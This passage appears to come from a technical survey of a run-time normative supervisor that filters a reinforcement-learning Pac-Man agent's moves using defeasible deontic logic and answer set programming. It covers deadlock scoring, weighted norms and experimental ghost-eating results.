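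$$\mathit{pacman}_{2,3},\ \mathit{ghost}_{2,5} \rightarrow_C \mathit{inNorthRange}$$

The next step is a constitutive norm: when a scared ghost is in north range, going north counts as eating it. The standard form in the table would make this

$$\mathit{scared},\ \mathit{inNorthRange},\ \mathit{North} \rightarrow_C \mathit{eat}$$

This expresses the norm correctly, but it doesn't produce a prohibition on an action, which is what the parser checks for. The rule derives *eat* only if *North* is already a fact, and the supervisor runs before Pac-Man has moved. The logic also doesn't derive a prohibition on going north from the prohibition on eating, so the parser would leave North on the list.

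Neufeld and colleagues' solution was to rewrite the norm as a relation between prohibitions. If going north counts as eating a ghost, then a prohibition on eating ghosts implies a prohibition on going north:

$$\mathit{scared},\ \mathit{inNorthRange},\ O(\neg\mathit{eat}) \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{North}$$

The rule comes from a constitutive norm, but it belongs with the regulative rules because its conclusion is a prohibition.

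Rules of this form can make longer chains. For a smaller Pac-Man maze, Neufeld wrote a norm base whose only obligation was to be benevolent. It also had constitutive norms under which eating a person counts as not being benevolent and eating a ghost counts as eating a person. The obligation to be benevolent therefore led to a prohibition on eating persons, then on eating ghosts, and finally on particular moves. Pac-Man behaved just as he did under the vegan norm, but the derivation linked the forbidden move to a general value.

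### Why the translator writes new rules at every step

The rule about (2,3) and (2,5) is useless once Pac-Man has moved. If the translator wrote out the rules for every position before the game, there would be as many as 11,000 range rules, ignoring walls (220 cells × 5 actions × up to 5 ghost positions in range of each action × 2 ghosts). For any single position of Pac-Man, there are at most 50.

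The translator generates only the rules that fit the current situation. Neufeld's reasons are that SPINdle slows down as the number of rules grows, and that irrelevant rules make it harder for a person to see what is going on in a given state.

Even so, the prover often repeats the same computation, because different moments in a game can produce the same theory. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, proposed computing the verdicts in advance and storing them in a "normative filter". The prover would then not need to run at each step, but a change in the norms would require recomputing the filter.

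### One decision from start to finish

Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3), a scared blue ghost is at (2,5), and the orange ghost is on the far side of the maze. No walls block Pac-Man, so all five actions are possible. The Q-values below are invented, but they resemble those of a policy that has learned to hunt ghosts.

| Action | Pac-Man's next cell | Steps from there to the ghost | Q-value | Verdict |
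|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | (2,4) | 1 | 190 | Forbidden |
| East | (3,3) | 3 | 74 | Allowed |
| West | (1,3) | 3 | 61 | Allowed |
| South | (2,2) | 3 | 52 | Allowed |
| Stop | (2,3) | 2 | 47 | Allowed |

The facts are $\mathit{pacman}_{2,3}$, $\mathit{ghost}_{2,5}$ and *scared*. SPINdle applies the range rule and derives *inNorthRange*. It also derives $+\partial_O\,\neg\mathit{eat}$, because the vegan norm has no conditions and no rule opposes it. All three conditions of the rule about going north hold, so SPINdle derives $+\partial_O\,\neg\mathit{North}$. For the other four actions the ghost is out of range, and SPINdle returns negative conclusions such as $-\partial_O\,\neg\mathit{East}$. The parser deletes North, so Pac-Man goes east, which has a Q-value of 74, instead of north, which has a Q-value of 190.

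If the ghost were not scared, the rule would not apply and North would stay on the list, even though a collision would lose the game. The norm base has no rule requiring Pac-Man to stay alive. A well-trained policy would avoid North anyway, because North would have a low Q-value.

East has the highest Q-value of the allowed actions, but it may not be the best action for an agent that has to obey the norm. The agent learned its Q-values in games where it could eat ghosts, so the 74 points may include the expected reward for turning round later and eating this one. The supervisor will block that too, so the agent can keep choosing moves that lead towards a reward it can't collect.

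### What the parser guarantees

Neufeld and colleagues define a set of compliant solutions by four conditions. The set must not be empty, it must contain only possible actions, no solution in it may violate a norm, and each solution must be internally consistent. The last condition matters for agents that can do several things at once, since a solution must not require two actions the agent cannot combine.

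Their general parsing procedure has four steps:

1. If SPINdle does not return a full set of conclusions, return an empty set.
2. Ignore conclusions that do not concern a possible action.
3. Include every action that SPINdle proved obligatory in every solution.
4. Exclude every action that SPINdle proved forbidden from every solution.

The paper proves that the result is either empty or a set of compliant solutions. Step 2 ensures that only possible actions appear. Steps 3 and 4 ensure that a solution includes what is obligatory and leaves out what is forbidden. If the theory proved an action both obligatory and forbidden, SPINdle would return neither conclusion, according to the paper's proof, and step 1 would produce an empty set. This can't happen in the vegan game, because its norms are all prohibitions.

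Pac-Man makes one move at a time, so the procedure can be shorter. The version in Neufeld's dissertation starts with all possible actions, runs SPINdle once and deletes every action for which it finds a prohibition. It needs no separate step for obligatory actions, because the translator adds rules under which an obligation to take one action forbids all the others. What remains is

$$A_C(s) = \{\,a \in A(s) \mid Th(s,N) \nvdash +\partial_O\,\neg a\,\}$$

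where A(s) is the set of all actions available in state s, and Th(s, N) is the theory built from the state and the norms. The proof is correct, but it establishes less than one might hope, because it takes "compliant" to mean "not provably forbidden". Where two norms of equal rank conflict, as in the ambulance example, the short procedure leaves the action on the list. An oversight by the person who should have ranked the norms then has the same effect as a permission.

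The definition also causes problems when the agent can fulfil an obligation in more than one way. Neufeld varies the example of the merchant and the bandits so that singing counts as negotiating, just as unloading the goods does. The merchant then has to do one or the other. But if the translator applies the obligation to each concrete action, as it did with the prohibition on eating, both unloading and singing become obligatory. An obligation to take one action forbids the rest, so these two obligations conflict even though the original norms did not.

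Neufeld's alternative is to test each action separately. The supervisor adds the action to the theory as a fact, runs SPINdle, and checks whether the theory derives an obligation that it cannot show to be fulfilled. If so, the action is a violation. When the supervisor adds *unload*, the theory derives *negotiate*, which fulfills the obligation, so the action stays on the list. Singing passes in the same way, but fighting fails. Constitutive norms can keep their natural form because the action is among the facts when the prover runs. However, SPINdle has to run once for each action instead of once for each state.

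Permissions need extra work under this test, because the natural form of "counts as" again makes a safe right turn at a red light a violation. Neufeld gets round this by adding the action through a defeasible rule instead of as a fact, and writing the permission as a defeater against it:

$$P(\mathit{right}) \leadsto_C \neg\mathit{right}$$

When the turn is permitted, the theory can no longer derive that the car is turning right, so it cannot derive that the car is proceeding either. This gives the correct verdict in a rather artificial way. If another norm required drivers to signal when turning right, it would not apply to a permitted turn, because the theory could not derive that the car is turning.

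### Errors the proof cannot detect

Both tests take the facts and rules as given. The facts are exact in Pac-Man, but Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that in more complex applications the agent may only be able to estimate them.

Whoever writes the rules can easily make small mistakes. The 2022 article describes a ghost as in north range if it is exactly one step from the cell Pac-Man would enter. Taken literally, this leaves out a ghost already in that cell, which is the most obvious case. In the 2021 paper, Neufeld and colleagues wrote "one or fewer", which must be the intended rule, and used a ghost at (2,4) as the example. With the narrower rule, the theory would contain no prohibition on walking straight into the ghost, but the proof about the parser would still hold.

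The cautious reading protects against uncertainty about the ghost's next move, but it also forbids some harmless actions. The supervisor receives the ghosts' positions but not their directions, so it treats a ghost that is moving away down a corridor like one that is approaching. Few harmless actions are forbidden in a game where a ghost can reach only a few cells in one step. In traffic, almost any action could lead to an accident, so the designer would have to decide which possibilities are reasonable enough to count. The logic provides no way to make that decision, because its rules contain no probabilities.

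### The ghost at the power pellet

The cautious reading covers uncertainty about where a ghost will be, but not about whether it will be scared. For example, say Pac-Man is again at (2,3) and the blue ghost at (2,5), but this time the ghost is not scared and there is a power pellet at (2,4). The rule against going north applies only if the ghost is scared, so North stays on the list. Pac-Man goes north as the ghost comes south. The game makes the ghosts scared as soon as he reaches the pellet, before it determines who eats whom, so Pac-Man eats the ghost.

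Neufeld and colleagues discovered this failure in a preliminary test of 100 vegetarian games, in which Pac-Man ate one blue ghost. The supervisor stores a violation report whenever it finds no compliant action, but it stored none for this ghost because Pac-Man had taken an action it judged compliant. Judging by the reports alone, Pac-Man complied perfectly. The researchers noticed the failure because they also counted the ghosts he ate.

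In 2021 Neufeld and colleagues compared the case to an agent that acts unethically because it cannot recognise the act as unethical. The 2022 article instead compares it to an agent whose circumstances change after it has committed itself. The earlier comparison seems closer, since the change was predictable and Pac-Man's own move caused it. The supervisor could not predict the change because the front-end translator leaves out the pellets and no rule describes what a power pellet does. Testing each action separately would not have helped, because adding *North* to the facts would still not make the ghost scared in the theory.

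The violation reports and the missing one together pointed to four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply with the information he had. Neufeld and colleagues marked these places as dangerous and added a norm against entering danger, with rules such as

$$\mathit{dangerInNorthRange},\ \mathit{ghostNearDanger},\ O(\neg\mathit{enterDanger}) \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{North}$$

With the new norm, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in another 100 games. The policy needed no retraining, but someone had to notice the uncounted ghost, trace it to the order in which the game updates its state, and mark the dangerous cells by hand.

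## Choosing when every action breaks a norm

The norm against entering dangerous places protected Pac-Man from traps at four known points in the maze. It can't protect him everywhere, because the ghosts can close in from both ends of a corridor. If both ghosts are scared and he must not eat either, the supervisor may forbid every action available to him, including standing still. He must still do something, so the supervisor needs a way to choose among actions that all break a norm.

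Such a deadlock can occur even when no norms conflict. The vegan norm base forbids only eating ghosts, but the ghosts can be positioned so that every available action violates it. When norms do conflict, the supervisor's response depends on whether someone has ranked them.

### Conflicts with and without a ranking

Neufeld tested a ranked conflict with "hungry vegetarian" Pac-Man, who must not eat ghosts but must eat the orange ghost whenever it is in range. The designer ranks the duty to eat the orange ghost above the rule that extends the ban to it. The logic then derives the duty but not the ban on eating the orange ghost, so Pac-Man breaks no norm by eating it and the supervisor generates no violation report.

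Neufeld questions whether the losing norm should always be disregarded entirely. A parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital deserves no penalty for speeding, but an agent whose own earlier choices created the conflict might deserve a small one, to discourage it from getting into such situations.

The norms that apply to the ambulance at the park gate conflict, and no ranking puts one above the other. Both of its actions stay on the list, so the policy picks the one with the higher Q-value.

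An employee who is due at work and at a birthday party at the same hour has a different problem, because neither rule forbids what the other requires. If the supervisor tests each action separately, it finds that both obligations hold and that every action violates at least one. It treats this as a deadlock and searches for the lesser evil.

The wording of a norm can therefore determine whether the supervisor detects an unranked conflict, though Neufeld does not discuss this. If the designer writes the birthday norm as a duty to stay away from work, the two rules contradict each other and the logic proves neither. The employee could then go to the cinema without violating any norm.

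### Scoring each action

For deadlocks, Neufeld and colleagues devised a procedure that examines the available actions one at a time:

1. Add the fact O(a) to the theory, as if action a were obligatory.
2. Run SPINdle on the enlarged theory.
3. Read SPINdle's log, which classifies every rule as applied, defeated or discarded.
4. Give the action a score:

$$\mathit{score}(a) = \#\mathit{applied} - \#\mathit{defeated}$$

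The supervisor passes the action with the highest score to the agent. If several actions tie, it passes them all, and the policy chooses among them.

The procedure treats a forbidden action as obligatory in order to defeat the rules against it. A fact overrides any defeasible rule for the opposite, so once the theory contains O(*North*) as a fact, every rule that would have forbidden going north is defeated. The number of defeated rules then serves as a count of violations, and the number of applied rules as a count of norms the agent complies with. Discarded rules don't affect the score, because their conditions do not hold. The procedure depends on writing prohibitions as defeasible rules, since a fact could not defeat a strict one.

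The inspiration was the economy principle of the Mīmāṃsā, an ancient Indian school of philosophy. In the seventh century, Kumārila discussed it as a way to resolve conflicts among the commands in the Vedas, the Indian sacred texts. As Neufeld and colleagues explain it, the principle is to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. The supervisor compares actions instead of norms. Counting also seems safer in Kumārila's setting, because the Vedas contain a fixed set of commands, while the number of rules in a norm base depends on who wrote it.

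The procedure runs SPINdle once for each available action. Each run takes time proportional to the size of the theory, so the total time is polynomial. In the vegan games that Neufeld and colleagues reported in 2022, evaluating a deadlock took 45.6 milliseconds on average and 114 at most, while SPINdle's ordinary conclusions took 1.1 milliseconds on average. Those theories rarely had more than 50 rules, and Pac-Man never has more than five actions. The delay is harmless in a simulated game, but a self-driving car might meet deadlocks in situations that require a very fast decision.

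### Pac-Man between two ghosts

Neufeld and colleagues work through a deadlock from a real violation report. Pac-Man can go east, go west or stop. One scared ghost is directly to the east, and the other is just around a corner to the northwest.

| Action | Why it counts as eating a ghost |
|---|---|
| East | A ghost is already in the cell |
| West | The ghost around the corner could step into the cell |
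| Stop | The ghost to the east could step into Pac-Man's cell |

SPINdle therefore derives three prohibitions. If the supervisor assumes that going east is obligatory, the prohibition on going east is defeated and the other two still apply, so going east scores 2 − 1 = 1. Going west and stopping get the same score. Other rules, such as those that determine whether a ghost is in range, add the same amount to each score, so the three actions tie and the supervisor passes them all to the policy.

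The researchers don't mention that the tied actions differ in how likely they are to break the norm. Going east takes Pac-Man into a cell with a ghost in it, whereas going west leads to eating a ghost only if one comes round the corner. The cautious reading treats both as violations, and the score cannot represent the difference. A policy that has learned to hunt ghosts will tend to break the tie by choosing the action most likely to result in eating one.

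Neufeld and colleagues offer a proof that only two situations in the vegan game leave no compliant action. Either Pac-Man is between two scared ghosts, as here, or one ghost has cornered him in a dead end. They argue that at a junction with three or four exits, two ghosts cannot block them all. This assumes that each ghost blocks only one exit. A ghost diagonally across from Pac-Man can block two if both of the cells between them are open, so the proof holds only in a maze with no open two-by-two block of cells.

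### Eating a ghost while standing still

The researchers then gave Pac-Man a contrary-to-duty obligation: if he does eat a ghost, he must do so while standing still. They call this version "passive vegan" and write the new norm as

$$\mathit{ctd}:\ \mathit{eat} \Rightarrow_O \mathit{Stop}$$

For this rule to work, the theory must be able to conclude from an assumed action that Pac-Man eats a ghost. The existing rules run only in the other direction, from a ban on eating to a ban on moving. Neufeld and colleagues therefore added a rule for each action, such as

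$$r_{\mathit{East}}:\ \mathit{scared},\ \mathit{inEastRange},\ O(\mathit{East}) \Rightarrow_O \mathit{eat}$$

This rule contradicts the vegan norm, $\Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{eat}$, and without a ranking neither would defeat the other. They added the superiority $r_{\mathit{East}} > \mathit{vegan}$, and did the same for the other four actions. When the supervisor assumes an action that counts as eating a ghost, the corresponding rule defeats the vegan norm.

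The 2022 version has a gap. Rule $r_{\mathit{East}}$ yields an *obligation* to eat, but the new norm has the plain fact *eat* as its condition. Neufeld's dissertation fills the gap with a further rule for each action, which derives the fact in the same circumstances:

$$\mathit{scared},\ \mathit{inEastRange},\ O(\mathit{East}) \rightarrow_C \mathit{eat}$$

Counting only the two norms themselves, the scores are now:

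| Assumed action | Do not eat ghosts | If you eat one, stand still | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | Defeated | Defeated | −2 |
| West | Defeated | Defeated | −2 |
| Stop | Defeated | Applied | 0 |

The second norm fails for east and west because Pac-Man can take only one action at a time, so an obligation to go either way rules out stopping. That leaves only Stop, which still breaks the vegan norm, and the supervisor still files a violation report.

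The new norm has no effect when a compliant action exists, because the supervisor assumes obligations only after its ordinary check finds no such action. Standing still therefore doesn't excuse Pac-Man for eating a ghost he could have avoided.

### Forrester's gentle murder

Neufeld and colleagues modelled the passive vegan on Forrester's paradox, which combines the two gentle-murder norms with the fact that Smith murders Jones. Most people want to conclude that Smith ought to murder Jones gently.

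In standard deontic logic, if doing one thing entails doing another, an obligation to do the first implies an obligation to do the second. Murdering Jones gently entails murdering him, so Smith's obligation to murder Jones gently implies an obligation to murder him, which contradicts the ban on murder.

Defeasible deontic logic has no such principle, so an obligation to murder gently implies an obligation to murder only if a designer writes a rule that derives one from the other. The passive vegan norm base contains a rule of this kind, $r_{\mathit{Stop}}$, which derives an obligation to eat a scared ghost from an obligation to stop beside it. The rule overrides the ban on eating ghosts because it is superior to the ban.

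This causes no problem for the supervisor because the obligation exists only in a temporary theory built to score one action. The supervisor doesn't use the theory's conclusions, and counts only which rules prevailed and which were defeated. However, someone who read the theory as an explanation of Pac-Man's duties would find that he ought to eat the ghost.

### Violations that trigger permissions

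A violation can also relax the norms. Neufeld and colleagues wrote two norm bases in which Pac-Man starts as a vegan and gains permission to eat ghosts once he has eaten one. Under "all-or-nothing", he may then eat any ghost for the rest of the game. Under "switch", he may eat only ghosts of the colour he has already eaten, so a vegan who eats the orange ghost becomes a vegetarian.

The supervisor normally builds its facts afresh at every step, which would erase the violation. The researchers therefore made it keep some facts for the whole game: *violated* with a colour, once Pac-Man has eaten a ghost of that colour, and plain *violated* once he has eaten either. A defeater then lifts the ban, where X stands for blue or orange:

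$$\text{all-or-nothing:}\quad \mathit{violated} \leadsto_O \mathit{eat}_X \qquad\qquad \text{switch:}\quad \mathit{violated}_X \leadsto_O \mathit{eat}_X$$

Pac-Man can violate the all-or-nothing norms only once per game, although he may then eat up to three more ghosts. He can violate the switch norms twice, once for each colour.

A permission of this sort is easy to confuse with a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* separates them with a well-known puzzle about a holiday cottage. Under the cottage's rules, there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. The third rule is an exception, so a seaside fence may be any colour. A white fence inland is still a violation, though not as bad as a red one. A designer who rewrote the second rule as "white fences are allowed" would remove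 much of the original ban.

With the all-or-nothing norms, the violation itself creates the exception, so the agent can gain from a first violation. The supervisor blocks that violation whenever it is avoidable, but a policy can still lead Pac-Man into places where he cannot avoid it. Neufeld and colleagues saw signs of this in agents that kept earning rewards for eating ghosts, and suggested that a learner should not collect rewards that result from a violation.

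### Counting rules instead of harms

The score does not depend on how serious a violation is. This works well enough in the vegan game, where all violations are of the same kind. The papers on the supervisor do not test it on norms that differ greatly in seriousness, but the effect is easy to work out. Suppose a self-driving car can either go straight and hit a pedestrian, or swerve across a solid line into a bus lane.

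| Rule | Assume "straight" | Assume "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| Going straight is forbidden, since it hits a pedestrian | Defeated | Applied |
| Swerving is forbidden, since it crosses a solid line | Applied | Defeated |
| Swerving is forbidden, since it enters a bus lane | Applied | Defeated |
| Score | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The car hits the pedestrian. Ranking the pedestrian rule above the other two would not prevent this, because the superiority relation only has an effect between rules with contradictory conclusions. A ban on going straight doesn't contradict a ban on swerving, so both scores would stay the same.

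Neufeld's remedy is to write the more important norm more than once. "Unfair vegan" Pac-Man has an extra rule against eating the blue ghost, so when he is trapped between the two ghosts he eats the orange one. The same method works for conflicts like the one between work and the party. For the car, two copies of the pedestrian rule would produce a tie, and three would make it swerve. But if the city then adds another rule against swerving, the scores tie again until someone writes a fourth copy. An external norm base was attractive partly because people could edit it easily, but here adding a minor traffic rule could change a decision about someone's life.

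The extra copies do not change what the logic can prove about anyone's duties, so two norm bases with the same logical content can lead to different choices. Neufeld uses this deliberately, but it could also happen by accident. For example, a driver behind a broken-down lorry may neither stop on the road nor cross the solid line. With one rule for each, the two options tie. If a city bylaw repeats the national ban on stopping and the designer enters both, the car will cross the line.

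Even a constitutive rule that only describes an action can distort the score, because the log includes constitutive rules. Suppose someone adds a rule that crossing the line counts as changing lanes, and no norm mentions changing lanes. The assumption that the car must cross then triggers one more rule, which raises the score for crossing. Neufeld acknowledges that there is no general proof that this procedure minimises violations, and that the result depends on how the designer implements constitutive norms.

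Testing each action separately gives a better count of the obligations it would leave unfulfilled, and Neufeld proved that this version always selects the actions that leave the fewest. It reuses conclusions from the ordinary check, so SPINdle does not have to run again. The count also explains why the pacifist merchant handed over its goods. In the dangerous area, fighting would have left two obligations unfulfilled, while unloading left only one.

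Duplicating a rule exactly doesn't change this count, because both copies produce the same obligation. To give a norm extra weight, the designer must add a second obligation under a new name, and a rule that fulfilling the original also fulfils the new one. A bylaw that restates a norm in slightly different words could add weight to it by accident. The count still favours going straight over sparing the pedestrian, because swerving breaks two obligations and going straight breaks one.

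### Penalties with weights and levels

A designer can specify how much each violation matters instead of counting them all equally. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter do this in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, using answer set programming (ASP). In ASP, a solver searches for sets of conclusions, called answer sets, that satisfy all the rules of a program. An ordinary constraint excludes any answer set that breaks it, whereas breaking a weak constraint only adds a penalty, which has a weight and a level. The solver minimises the total weight at the highest level first and uses lower levels only to break ties.

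The program generates candidate answer sets that specify, for each action, whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent takes it. It excludes every candidate in which the agent neglects an obligation or does something forbidden, so it cannot represent an obligation that holds but goes unfulfilled. When the agent has to break a norm, the obligation is missing from the answer set, and a weak constraint penalises its absence.

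They illustrate this with Plato's dilemma, in which a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner but has to take a child to hospital. With one weak constraint for each duty, the encoding is

$$
\begin{aligned}
&:\sim\ \neg O(\mathit{help}),\ \mathit{emergency}.\quad [1:3]\\
&:\sim\ \neg O(\mathit{meet}).\quad [1:2]
\end{aligned}
$$

The numbers in brackets are the weight and the level. The first line imposes a penalty of 1 at level 3 if there is an emergency and the answer set lacks the duty to help. The second imposes a penalty of 1 at level 2 if the answer set lacks the duty to meet the friend. An ordinary constraint rules out doing both. Omitting the duty to meet the friend for dinner carries a lower-priority penalty than omitting the duty to help the child, so the only optimal answer set contains the duty to help.

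Hatschka and colleagues put such a program in the place of SPINdle, so that it filtered Pac-Man's actions. One of their norm bases, "weak vegan", has three norms:

| Norm | Weight | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Do not eat the blue ghost | 1 | 3 |
| Do not eat the orange ghost, unless you have already eaten a ghost | 1 | 2 |
| After eating a ghost, stop for one move | 1 | 2 |

Ordinary constraints connect these norms to Pac-Man's moves. If eating the blue ghost is forbidden, so is any move that could lead to it, and the program may not forbid every move. Suppose Pac-Man is trapped as before, with the blue ghost to the east and the orange one around the corner to the northwest. Keeping both bans would forbid every move, so the solver must lift one. Lifting the ban on the blue ghost carries a penalty of 1 at level 3, and lifting the ban on the orange ghost carries a penalty of 1 at level 2. Because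 level 3 takes priority, the solver lifts the orange ban, and Pac-Man goes west. The same program handles ordinary moves and deadlocks, so it needs no separate search for the least bad move.

Levels also solve the pedestrian case. If the pedestrian norm is at level 3 and the two traffic norms are at level 2, the car swerves, no matter how many more traffic norms are added at level 2. But this priority has no limit. If a household robot's norm against scratching people is one level above its norm against damaging property, the robot must wreck a whole room if that is the only way to avoid scratching someone once.

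Norms at the same level can be traded against each other by weight. Hatschka and colleagues describe three obligations that together matter as much as a fourth, and give each of the three a weight of k and the fourth 3k. If these are the only norms at that level, only the factor of 3 makes a difference, not the value of k, and that factor comes entirely from the designer's judgement. Neufeld raises the same concern about graded penalties in training, where someone also has to justify the weights.

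The method assigns each obligation a level based on the designer's statements about which obligations are more important than others. Obligations that outrank no others go to level 2, those that outrank only level 2 obligations go to level 3, and so on. The resulting levels also rank obligations that nobody has compared. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their approach makes all obligations comparable, and that some normative systems may need obligations that cannot be compared.

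An example that is not from the paper shows how this could go wrong. A designer ranks preventing injury above protecting property, and protecting property above keeping quiet, which puts them at levels 4, 3 and 2. Respecting privacy has no stated ranking, so it goes to level 2, and the robot will sacrifice privacy to protect property. The designer then adds a norm about keeping the camera lens clean and ranks it below privacy, which moves privacy up to level 3, the same level as property. If the designer also adds a norm about polishing the camera's casing and ranks it below the lens norm, privacy rises to level 4, the same level as preventing injury.

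## What the run-time filter achieved in Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues published six tests of 100 games each in 2021, using agents trained on 100 games. For the 2022 article, they trained agents on 250 games and ran 1,000 games per test, with some new norm bases that made winning harder. These early results come from a single maze and a simple policy built from a few features. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) have since moved to neural networks in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*.

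In the table, "avoiding" and "hunting" stand for the ghost-avoiding and ghost-hunting policies. Ghosts are averages per game, blue first.

| Norms | Policy | Won, 2021 | Won, 2022 | Score, 2021 | Score, 2022 | Ghosts, 2021 | Ghosts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Avoiding | 88% | 90.5% | 1,189 | 1,208 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.007 / 0.06 |
| None | Hunting | 87% | 90.9% | 1,504 | 1,608 | 0.89 / 0.81 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
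| Vegan | Avoiding | 89% | 91.4% | 1,193 | 1,217 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.005 / 0.015 |
| Vegan | Hunting | 92% | 90.7% | 1,212 | 1,210 | 0 / 0 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
| Vegetarian | Hunting | 94% | 89.3% | 1,414 | 1,344 | 0.01 / 0.79 | 0 / 0.79 |
| Vegetarian, avoid danger | Hunting | 87% | 90.1% | 1,336 | 1,361 | 0 / 0.88 | 0 / 0.81 |
| Vegan, all-or-nothing | Hunting | – | 91.4% | – | 1,232 | – | 0.048 / 0.049 |
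| Vegan, switch | Hunting | – | 90.6% | – | 1,216 | – | 0.025 / 0.043 |
| Vegan, cautious | Hunting | – | 13.9% | – | 28 | – | 0 / 0 |
| Vegan, over-cautious | Hunting | – | 0% | – | −175 | – | 0 / 0 |

Under the plain vegan norm, the supervisor cut the number of ghosts the hunting agent ate in 1,000 games from about 1,740 to 43, and the agent won as often as before. Neufeld and colleagues note that the avoiding agent's win rate was almost one percentage point higher with the supervisor than without it. Chance can easily produce a difference that small in 1,000 games, or a difference of five points in the 100-game tests.

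The hunting agent's average score fell by 398 points, about 340 of them from ghosts it no longer ate. Since the win rate hardly changed, most of the other 60 or so must come from extra time steps or from food left uneaten in the games it lost. So even apart from the points for eating ghosts, the filter made Pac-Man a slightly less efficient player.

The vegan result alone is not a strong argument for a supervisor. Without one, the avoiding agent scored about as many points and ate only 67 ghosts in 1,000 games, so a designer could have got nearly the same behaviour by leaving one feature out of the policy. The vegetarian result is more impressive because, with one norm deleted and no retraining, the same hunting policy ate 790 orange ghosts and no blue ones in 1,000 games.

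Neufeld and colleagues also tested an agent that moved at random. It ate 14 ghosts in 1,000 games without norms and 3 under the vegan norm, but it never won, so a low ghost count means little unless the agent can also play well.

### From no ghosts to 43

In 2021 the hunting agent ate no ghosts under the vegan norm, which Neufeld and colleagues called full compliance. In 2022 it ate about 0.04 per game. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference. If each ghost is an independent accident, an agent with the later rate would get through 100 games without eating a ghost less than 2% of the time. The later agent had more training, and the tables don't show how much results vary between trained agents. The higher figure is more trustworthy because another supervised hunting agent, trained on 300 games in the same maze for *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, also ate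 43 ghosts in 1,000 games.

The supervisor's records show that in the vast majority of violations, Pac-Man was between two scared ghosts, in a corridor or at one of the maze's 16 corners, with no compliant action left. The dead-end trap occurred once in two thousand games.

The supervisor could not prevent these traps because it acts too late. Suppose two scared ghosts are eight cells apart in a corridor and Pac-Man is about to step between them. No ghost is within range of that step, so the supervisor allows it, and the policy assigns it a high value because each ghost is worth 200 points. The supervisor also allows the next few steps, and by the time it forbids anything, the ghosts may have closed in from both sides. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) criticises the supervisor for not accounting for violations by future actions.

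The policy also affects how often Pac-Man gets trapped. The avoiding agent ate 20 ghosts and the hunting agent ate 43 under the same norm and filter, presumably because the avoiding agent keeps its distance from ghosts. The hunting agent's best vegan game scored 1,708 points, which is 338 more than a player can reach without eating ghosts, so Pac-Man must have eaten at least two.

### Learning the norm from demonstrations

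Noothigattu and colleagues got a similar ghost count without writing the norm down. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain recorded good behaviour. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of food pellets eaten, ghosts eaten, wins and losses, then searched for weights under which the best policy would produce about the same totals as the recorded games.

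The recordings did not come from people. Noothigattu and colleagues trained an agent on the ordinary score plus a penalty of 1,000 points for each ghost eaten, and made it choose a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. From 100 of its games, the program arrived at these weights:

| Event | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| Eating a food pellet | +0.003 |
| Winning | +0.055 |
| Losing | −0.234 |
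| Eating a ghost | −0.971 |

Eating a ghost was thus about four times as bad as losing the game. Over 100 games, a policy trained on this reward averaged 0.03 ghosts eaten and 1,268.5 points per game.

Neufeld and colleagues fairly call their results comparable, since three ghosts in 100 games are too few to tell apart from 20 or 43 in 1,000. The trained policy scored about 60 points more than the supervised hunting agent. This lead may have nothing to do with the norm, although an agent that learned the norm might be expected to play better than one whose actions are only filtered. The unrestricted agent of Noothigattu and colleagues also outscored Neufeld's, by 1,676 points to 1,608.

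The figure of 0.03 belongs to the constraint policy playing alone. In the full system, the component that switches between this policy and the score-maximising one is a contextual bandit, a learner that picks one of several options on the basis of a description of the situation, and finds out from the resulting reward how good the choice was. The description here was just the distance to the nearest scared ghost, plus a constant. The bandit's reward for a choice was

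$$\lambda\,\big(r^C + \gamma V^C(s')\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\big(r^R + \gamma V^R(s')\big)$$

where r^C is the reward under the learned constraint, r^R is the reward in the game, and V^C(s′) and V^R(s′) are the values of the next state under each of the two policies. The designer sets λ, which determines how much the constraint counts.

Noothigattu and colleagues tried a range of values for λ. The agent ate many ghosts at values up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22. At moderate settings it learned a sensible routine, playing for points until it ate a power pellet and then following the constraint policy until the ghosts recovered. Unlike a written prohibition, this method requires a designer to choose λ, and the designer could not tell in advance from the number alone that the agent would mostly stop eating ghosts above 0.22.

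Learning from examples spares people from working out when a ghost is "in north range". But someone still had to guess what the norm might be about, since the program could penalise eating ghosts only because the number of ghosts eaten was one of its four quantities. To learn the vegetarian norm, it would have needed separate counts for blue and orange ghosts.

### Reasoning time and a different reasoner

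In the vegan games, reasoning averaged 1.1 milliseconds for an ordinary move and 45.6 milliseconds for a deadlock. The slowest ordinary move took 97 milliseconds. Neufeld and colleagues expect this overhead to limit the supervisor's usefulness where an agent must process a lot of data very quickly, because the agent consults the supervisor before every action.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* repeated the experiment with an answer set solver instead of SPINdle. The average running time fell from 10.1 seconds to 6.7 seconds. At 1.1 milliseconds per move, SPINdle's reasoning would take about a fifth of a second in a game of 200 moves, so most of the 10.1 seconds must be spent on something else, such as translation or the game itself.

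Hatschka and colleagues also report that the agent ate fewer ghosts with their version. Under the vegan norm, it ate 31 in 1,000 games instead of 43, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the vegetarian norm, they compare their 0.001 blue ghosts per game with 0.01 for the original supervisor, but the 0.01 comes from the preliminary test of 100 games. In the original supervisor's 1,000-game test, the agent ate no blue ghosts.

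The "weak vegan" norms, which rank sparing the blue ghost above sparing the orange one, had a clearer effect. Pac-Man ate 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones in 1,000 games. When he had to eat one of them, he nearly always ate the orange one.

### Revising the norms from violation reports

Each violation report contains the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and the available actions, so someone can reconstruct the situation and decide whether the agent, the norms or the maze was at fault.

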